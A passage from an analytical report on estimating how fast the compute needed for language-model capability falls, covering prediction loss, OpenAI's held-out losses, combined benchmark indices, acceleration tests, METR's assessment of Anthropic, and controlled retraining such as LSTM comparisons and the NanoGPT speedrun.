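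Their figures for the transformer allow a rough check of this. Switching to a transformer lowered the loss by about 4.6%, equivalent to a 7.2-fold reduction in compute. At that rate, a loss that is 1% too low looks like a 1.5-fold reduction. If more favourable preprocessing settings had gradually lowered the measured losses by 1% over nine years, a true halving time of 8.8 months would have looked like 8.4. A 3% error would have turned 9.8 months into 8.4. The error would have had to reach about 21% to produce the whole 22,000-fold gain. Preprocessing could therefore have shortened the estimate by a month or so, but it can't have created the trend.

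Contamination could have had an effect of similar size. Many later models trained on web text, which often includes Wikipedia, so they may have seen the articles in WikiText's test set. Searching the training data for matching passages finds only some of the overlap. But many older models trained on the training portions of WikiText or Penn Treebank, which closely resemble the test text. This advantage makes later progress look too slow, while contamination makes it look too fast, and it is unclear which bias is larger.

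The second bias is a form of task-specific training, and it affects any comparison between models trained on different data. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if its methods are no more efficient. For this reason, in the experiment with old and new data sets described earlier (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*), Patel and Han (2026) chose benchmarks over loss on a fixed text, even though benchmark scores were noisier.

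The choice of text can change an efficiency estimate several-fold. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, compares the company's training method with open models, using bits per byte on three kinds of text that Magic had kept out of training. The table shows how much less compute Magic's method needs to reach each open model's loss.

| Compared with | Program code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
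|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48× | 45× | 127× |
| Kimi K2 | 31× | 41× | 58× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47× | 35× | 15× |

Mathematical reasoning gives the largest saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro and the smallest over Nemotron 3 Ultra, so no single correction for text type would work for every model. If Magic's model had come out exactly a year after Nemotron 3 Ultra, the halving time would be 2.2 months on code and 3.1 months on mathematical reasoning.

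### OpenAI's record

OpenAI tests its models on its own code, which isn't on the public web. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76 produced what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of 37%, and the recent model 47%.

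*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, excluding an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If compute had grown at a constant rate, the decline would have slowed instead, because under a scaling law each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

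Progress in the earlier years was very uneven, which the straight line averages out. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in roughly a year at most, a drop that would have taken more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. After GPT-4, losses hardly changed for almost three years, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Part of the sevenfold contrast therefore comes from averaging a year of fast progress with a long period of little change.

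OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information explains most of the fall. gw says it is widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements and then quickly trained larger models, the loss would fall steeply without any sudden increase in the pace of research. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR's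 analysis for leaving it out.

On this account, the fall in loss after February 2026 doesn't measure the rate of progress in methods, because some of the methods behind it date from the years when losses stood still. The pause doesn't show a lack of progress either, because a developer that matches an old model's loss with half the compute has achieved one halving, yet the two models appear at the same height on a graph of loss against date. OpenAI published dates and losses without training compute, so nobody outside the company can calculate a halving time from them. Raschka wants the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

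### Doubts about the measurements

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected several doubts about the data. One is that the published losses may not correct for a change of tokenizer, from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the newer o200k in GPT-4o. If o200k needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.86 with cl100k. The published losses would then fail to show a real improvement after GPT-4, and the later speed-up would look too large.

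The switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer. The loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies with different tokenizers might have to report bits per byte, and that they would need other test texts because OpenAI doesn't normally share its own.

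The sample of code is also small, as OpenAI admits. Random error alone is unlikely to have caused the jump. If the losses on individual tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of their average is 0.02 for 10,000 tokens and 0.002 for a million. All the models predict the same tokens, so comparing them cancels part of this error. A small sample is more likely to mislead by being unrepresentative. If it came mostly from a few projects, and newer models had trained on a lot of similar code, their losses would fall further on the sample than on code in general.

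Toby Ord, whose analysis of reasoning models appears in the previous section, suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that it is possible with so little held-out data. gw's account gives some reason to believe the jump is real, because the curve bends at a model that OpenAI had described as a large step in pretraining. Measuring the same 13 models' losses on a second, larger text, in bits per byte, would test Ord's suspicion directly.

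### The unknown floor

Loss has no ceiling at 100%, but it can't fall below the floor E, and OpenAI says it doesn't know where the floor is for its own code. Near the floor, a small fall in loss can require an enormous increase in effective compute. The simplified scaling law

loss = E + A × C^(−0.15)

shows how much this matters, with C standing for effective compute. The exponent of 0.15 is an assumption for illustration, as are the floors below, because OpenAI has published neither.

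Suppose the loss falls from 0.871 to 0.761. This is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5, at 0.876, to the model that produced the mathematical results. Subtracting the floor from each loss and dividing removes A, and the growth in effective compute is

((0.871 − E) / (0.761 − E))^(1/0.15)

With a floor of 0.5, the two differences are 0.371 and 0.261, and effective compute grew about 10-fold. With a floor of 0.7, they are 0.171 and 0.061, and effective compute grew about 960-fold.

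Neither figure alone measures a gain in efficiency, because the developer may also have used more compute. The next table assumes that the later model took ten times as many operations to train and came out 8.5 months after the earlier one, which is how long loss takes to fall by 0.11 at METR's faster rate.

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute | Gain in efficiency | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
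| 0.5 | 10× | 1.04× | more than 10 years |
| 0.6 | 32× | 3.2× | 5.0 months |
| 0.65 | 99× | 9.9× | 2.6 months |
| 0.7 | 960× | 96× | 1.3 months |

The same two losses could therefore reflect almost no progress in methods or progress faster than nearly any published estimate. The last row is probably too extreme for OpenAI's code, because the company expects future models to reach losses of 0.68 to 0.7. If that expectation is right, the floor must be lower than those values.

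The estimated growth in effective compute also depends on the exponent. With a floor of 0.5, an exponent of 0.10 would raise the estimate from 10-fold to 34-fold, and an exponent of 0.20 would reduce it to 6-fold.

A developer can narrow the range by training several models with the same methods and different amounts of compute. Suppose doubling the compute lowers the loss from 0.871 to 0.834. With a floor of 0.5, this fits the exponent of 0.15. With a floor of 0.7, the exponent would have to be about 0.35, and the fall to 0.761 would represent a 19-fold growth in effective compute instead of 960-fold. Uncertainty about the floor would then change the answer by a factor of two instead of almost a hundred. This may also be why the floor made so little difference to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. They fitted the exponents to the same data, so the exponents could adjust when they set the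 floor to zero.

Outsiders can't make this correction for OpenAI's models without the losses and training compute of such a series. Anthropic has revealed slightly more about compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. That upper limit is too vague to calculate a halving time from.

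### Gains made after pretraining

Prediction loss describes the base model, before reinforcement learning and other later training. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning step by step before answering greatly increases what a model can do but does nothing to its loss. The report in IT之家 gives losses for four OpenAI models next to their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

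| Model | Prediction loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and 22 points in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the capability gap to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's estimate in the previous section equated o1's reasoning improvement on GPQA Diamond with about nine times GPT-4o's training compute, but a halving time based on loss does not count that improvement.

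Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses, but their capability scores are 130, 133 and 140.

The two measures can even show fast progress at different times. The prediction loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It noted that this acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. An analyst who followed only loss would have seen a pause and then a sudden acceleration in 2026.

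Leaving out post-training made little difference for most of the period that Ho and colleagues studied, but it matters much more for models since o1. A halving time based on loss can still describe how quickly the compute needed for a capable base model falls, but it is too long for the finished model whenever post-training has improved.

Loss can also stop being a good measure once developers aim at it. Kaplan warns that a limit based on loss would be easier to manipulate than one based on abilities. Even without a limit, developers can reach a loss target in ways that may not help with anything else. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model retrieved hints based on short sequences of tokens.

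OpenAI wants to use loss, together with other measurements, to set common limits on how far companies develop models they can't yet monitor properly. Kaplan objects that limiting pretraining could push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue the wrong goals. A limit based on loss alone would also have applied to GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's index.

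## Combining benchmarks and retraining old methods

Prediction loss doesn't measure what developers add after pretraining, and a single benchmark covers too narrow a range of ability to track models for long. A combined index addresses both problems by using scores on many benchmarks to calculate one capability scale. In controlled retraining, researchers instead train models themselves, using old and new methods on the same data, so the results don't depend on what developers chose to do or disclose.

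### One scale from many benchmarks

Anson Ho, Rohin Shah and three co-authors built a combined index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that every score follows one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function from the earlier sections. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α depends on how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, α is high, and scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability.

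The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Every model has scores on at least four benchmarks. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the index has no built-in trend over time.

Overlapping tests allow the index to continue when a benchmark saturates. In this invented example, the old and new models have no test in common:

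| Model | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not tested |
| Middle | 73% | 12% |
| New | not tested | 50% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 2. Dividing each score's log-odds by 2 then gives the distance between the model and the test. The old model is 0.5 units below the medium test and the middle model is 0.5 units above it, so the middle model is 1 unit better than the old one. The middle model is 1 unit below the hard test and the new model is level with that test, so the new model is 2 units better than the old one. A longer chain of such comparisons can connect GPT-2 to models that have saturated every test GPT-2 could attempt.

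The equation fixes only the distances between models and benchmarks, so the researchers had to choose a zero point and a unit. They gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The capability of the best model available rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

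Epoch AI applies the same approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new scores come in. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 points. Models far from those two reference points have very uncertain scores. In data Epoch AI published with the index, GPT-4 scores 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. That interval spans 18 points, more than the best models gain in a year, so an analyst who uses GPT-4's score as a threshold knows only roughly what level later models have to match.

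### From the index to a halving time

To get from capability to compute, the Rosetta Stone paper uses a second equation:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of a model's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

k is hard to estimate because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. The researchers therefore compared models within a family, which differ in size but share a training recipe. They had enough data for three families of Meta's models, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units.

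With that slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, leaving out distilled ones. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year, which is a halving time of 4.7 months. The result depends heavily on which family supplies the slope:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Fall in compute per year (95% interval) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
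| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) | 5.2 months |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) | 6.0 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) | 2.8 months |

Taken together, the intervals run from 1× to 50× a year, or from no halving at all to one every 2.1 months.

LLaMA 3.1 gives such a high rate because k affects the calculation twice. A smaller k means that compute adds less to capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed progress, and the yearly rise in b is larger. The calculation then divides this larger rise by the smaller k. Dividing LLaMA 2's rise of 0.26 by 0.12 instead of 0.20 would by itself increase the rate from 4× to about 9×, and the larger rise in b accounts for the rest of the increase.

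The researchers can't explain why LLaMA 3.1 has such a low slope. Distillation could explain it by making the family's small models unusually good, but as far as the researchers know, Meta did not distil them. They are more suspicious of this estimate than of the others but found no strong reason to drop it.

In Epoch AI's later index scores, the slope flattens between the LLaMA 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The larger model takes about 5.8 times as much compute if both train on the same amount of text, but it scored only 2.7 points higher. In the first LLaMA family, going from 33 to 65 billion parameters took about twice the compute and added 3.4 points. The largest LLaMA 3.1 model may therefore have used its compute poorly, as many people suspected in the dispute over Scher's estimate, but the intervals around the scores are too wide to be sure.

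The paper's other calculations use the same index but attribute progress to compute and methods differently:

| Method | Fall in compute per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from the LLaMA families, most capable models | 6× (1× to 50×) | 4.7 months |
| Slope from the LLaMA families, models with the best methods (highest b) | 9× (3× to 40×) | 3.8 months |
| Slope from all models with known compute, most capable models | 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×) | 8.4 months |
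| Regression on compute and release date | 20× (7× to 40×) | 2.8 months |
| Cheapest models within narrow bands of capability | 10× (2× to 400×) | 3.6 months |

The third row probably understates progress. Its slope ignores release dates, so it attributes to compute the gains from better methods that arrived at the same time as larger training runs. The regression in the fourth row includes dates and gives a much higher rate, but like other regressions it does not separate the effects of compute and date well. The last row comes from threshold lines, and the researchers trust it least.

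Combining benchmarks solves only part of the problem, since central estimates range from 2.7× to 20× a year. Even if the combined index measured capability perfectly, an analyst would still have to work out how much of each gain came from compute.

The second equation also assumes that methods improve equally at every scale. If better methods raise k as well as b, the compute requirement falls faster for large models than for small ones, and no single halving time describes both. The researchers lacked the data to test this assumption.

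### Which errors average out

An index reduces errors that affect one benchmark at a time. The average model in the Rosetta Stone data has about seven scores, so a leaked test that inflates one of them has roughly a seventh of the effect it would have if used alone. Lucky guesses partly cancel in the same way. Saturated tests also distort estimates less than in a regression on log-odds, because the program fits raw scores. A strong model's expected score on an easy test hardly changes with its capability, so an extra point at 98% has little influence.

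The choice of benchmarks seems to matter less for the index than for single-benchmark estimates. The researchers refitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

Dropping benchmarks at random can't reveal an error that most of them share. If newer models have had more practice with multiple-choice questions, their scores rise on every multiple-choice test in the data, and averaging doesn't remove any of that gain. Longer reasoning has the same effect. Many of the scores also came from outside organisations that used different prompts and software. Where a model had several scores on one benchmark, the researchers kept the highest. Newer models may well have more scores to choose from, which would favour them.

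The equation itself also ignores the minimum score that guessing produces and the maximum score that wrong answer keys allow. It gives each benchmark equal weight, so splitting one test into two similar halves would double that test's weight without adding information. The benchmarks probably over-represent mathematics and reasoning.

If developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. To test this, the researchers compared nine benchmarks that at least one major developer had publicly reported with ten that none had, all from 2024 or later. Models did look more capable on the first group, by 0.12 units on average, but randomly dividing the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference was not statistically significant.

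A gap of 0.12 units still corresponds to a twofold saving in compute at the average slope. If the whole gap had arisen within one year, the true rise in b would be 0.177 instead of 0.297, and the estimate would fall from 6× to about 3× a year, with a halving time of 7.9 months. If the gap was equally large for older models, it would cancel out and leave the estimate unchanged. The comparison also can't detect training that helps on both groups, such as training on many programming problems.

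Finally, two models can reach the same index score with different abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A halving time on the index therefore describes how quickly the compute needed for an average level across its benchmarks falls, and the rate for programming alone may be quite different.

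### Whether progress has sped up

With longer records, researchers can test whether capabilities are rising faster than before. The Rosetta Stone paper fitted two connected lines to the best models' capabilities and found a bend in spring 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just below the twofold increase the researchers had set as their threshold for an acceleration. They also tested the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average.

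Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to the early part of each record and measured how well each curve predicted the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. A curve that only fits past data should predict later data poorly.

Epoch AI applied the test to four measures:

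| Measure | What it combines | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores on many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's time horizon (logarithm) | Success on tasks of different lengths | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Questions from several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code | No |

On the first three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't establish an exact rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

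The three positive results are less independent than they look. MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME competition are all part of the mathematics index, and they were also among the 38 benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone paper. More importantly, all three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and developers can use the same kind of check to reward a model during reinforcement learning. A surge of training on checkable tasks would speed up all three measures even if models improved no faster at anything else, so the measures may agree because they favour the same kinds of task. When METR enlarged its test suite, it also said that its own trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

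WeirdML V2 may be a useful check because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which Epoch AI acknowledges may be too little to detect a change.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid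 slowdown calls* quotes a passage in which METR says the past year's progress on benchmarks matched that of the two years before it.

The result depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. Anthropic's earlier estimate, from before METR added the newest internal models, was about 1.7. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

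METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. If so, better methods must account for the extra progress, and the halving time could be much shorter. In the Rosetta Stone paper's average figures, more compute supplied about 0.25 of the 0.55 units gained each year, and better methods supplied about 0.30. At 1.9 times the pace, the yearly gain would be 1.05 units. If compute still supplied 0.25, methods would have to supply 0.79, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 110 a year instead of 6.

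A 110-fold yearly saving, or a halving every 1.8 months, is hard to believe. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's models respond to compute as the LLaMA families did, which nobody outside the company can check. Reinforcement learning may have made extra compute more useful than it was for LLaMA, which would raise k and reduce the saving. The index may also be rising faster than the models' general ability. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Measured against such a slow period, ordinary progress would look like an acceleration.

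The finding is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's researchers also disagreed with each other about parts of the assessment. OpenAI's prediction losses, which don't depend on checkable tasks, fell faster in 2026 too. That makes it less likely that a shared artifact explains the whole speedup, but the losses came from another company and may reflect years of delayed improvements.

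### Retraining old methods

Every estimate so far in this section compares models that developers built for their own purposes. In controlled retraining, researchers build the models to be compared:

1. Choose an old method and a new one.
2. Train both on the same text with several different amounts of compute.
3. Measure the prediction loss of every model on the same unseen text.
4. Plot loss against compute for each method, and read off how much more compute the old method needs to reach a given loss.

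Both methods use the same training text, so neither gets an advantage from contamination or from data that resemble the test. The researchers know exactly how much compute they used, and differences between companies can't bias the result. Patel and Han used this approach with benchmark scores, training models with recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, went further back, comparing a modern transformer with an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was the leading design for language before the transformer. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

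The saving from the same design change therefore depends on model size. On the graph of performance against compute, the new method's line is steeper, so the gap between the lines widens as compute increases. A 6.3-fold saving is 2.7 halvings, and a 26-fold saving is 4.7. Two analysts who studied the same years, one with small models and one with models trained on 30 times as much compute, would report halving times that differ by a factor of almost 1.8, even if neither made a mistake.

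Between the two measurements, the advantage grew about 4.1-fold while compute grew 30-fold. If it kept growing at the same rate relative to compute in larger models, it would reach about 14,000× at 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI extended the paper's fitted curve and estimates a total gain of more than 20,000×. Gundlach and colleagues' more careful calculation gives an average gain of 2.23× a year at that scale, which means the compute needed halves every 10.4 months.

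Most of the gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from a new balance between model size and training data. Researchers at DeepMind recommended that balance in 2022 after finding that developers had been training models on too little text. The other innovations studied contributed much less, and their benefit didn't grow with scale.

If nobody had invented anything after 2022 and developers had only trained larger models, the old methods would still have fallen further behind at each new scale. An analyst who compared each year's largest models with their LSTM equivalents would have recorded steady progress in methods. Much of the efficiency gain reported as a halving time may therefore be a by-product of growing compute budgets. That part of the gain would stop if budgets stopped growing, and a developer who can afford only small training runs would not get it.

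The evidence for gains this large is weak, because the experiments used only 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTMs less than 10^17. The figure at 10^23 FLOP therefore extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude, or six for the LSTMs. If the transformer's advantage stopped growing at 10^18 FLOP, the two measurements above would imply a gain of about 110× at larger scales instead of 14,000×. Testing this directly would require training LSTMs with far more compute than anyone has reason to use on them. Ho reports that the project was short of compute even for the experiments it ran.

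The estimate of 2.23× a year also leaves out post-training, and it takes its figure for better data from earlier research. Retraining could in principle include both, but someone would have to reconstruct an earlier year's data and post-training, much of which developers never published.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest mentioned earlier, provides a continuous series of controlled retraining runs. Each run uses the same text, target loss and hardware (eight Nvidia H100 processors). The record time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold speedup, which means it halved every 4.4 months on average.

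The rules remove several sources of error. Contestants can't switch to data that better match the test, and they must all reach the same threshold. Cheaper or faster processors don't count as progress. Nobody has to estimate how much hardware a secretive company used, and anyone can rerun a winning entry to check its time.

But the contest measures time, and a run can finish sooner without using fewer operations. Contestants can rewrite the software so that the processors spend less time waiting for data, or use less precise arithmetic that the hardware performs faster. If such changes tripled operations per second, the compute requirement would have fallen only about 10-fold, and its halving time would be 6.6 months. The faster software would still lower the cost of training, but the improvement would not count under a rule based on FLOP.

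The starting point also affects the rate. The 45-minute entry was a reimplementation of the smallest version of GPT-2, a design from 2019, so contestants could start with improvements others had already published. Some of the 31-fold gain therefore came from research done before the contest. Spreading the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 would give a halving time of about 17 months, close to the 18 months Patel and Han found for a similar period. That figure is too long if contestants found most of the improvements themselves, so the two calculations give a range for the halving time.

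The contest's largest remaining gap is its small scale. Many techniques that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good at small scale disappoint at large scale. The reverse also happens, as the comparison with LSTMs shows, so a contest among small models may miss the changes that matter most to large developers. It may also reward tricks that are useful only in the contest, such as the retrieved hints described earlier.

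### What the overall estimates combine

Ho has worked on three of the main estimates. His own best guess for Epoch AI is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Unlike the estimates based on prediction loss, it is meant to include post-training. He believes progress is rapid mainly because several approaches with different weaknesses all allow for a rate of several times a year. He is much less committed to the number itself, which he says might change from one day to the next.

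He also finds a rate of 10× a year hard to reconcile with what developers have changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs differ in many details, but none of these looks large enough to explain a millionfold gain. Better data and gains that grow with scale could help explain it, but Ho doubts that either is enough on its own. He notes that capabilities kept improving over the past year although training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

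Published rates agree less than they appear to, because some of them measure different things. Ho's list contains three central estimates of 3× a year. The first is the 2024 estimate from prediction loss, which covers only pretraining. The second, by Whitfill and two colleagues, also covers mostly pretraining and has an interval from 2× to 40×. The third comes from an Anthropic policy document and covers only improvements after pretraining. Anthropic calls it informal and gives no reasoning for it.

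Savings in pretraining and savings after it multiply, so treating the three estimates as independent measurements of one quantity would give an analyst false confidence in 3× a year. If both 3× rates were right, the total would be 9× a year, and the halving time would be 3.8 months instead of 7.6. The Anthropic figure is too weak to support a total of 9×, though that total is close to Ho's guess.

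In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes lists halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months together and makes the same objection to them. The eight-month figure is an average over a period that includes the arrival of the transformer, whereas the seven-and-a-half-month figure is for the cost of running a model, which can fall because developers have distilled a large model into a small one. Averaging the three gives about seven months, but that isn't the halving time for the cost of training, copying or running a frontier model.
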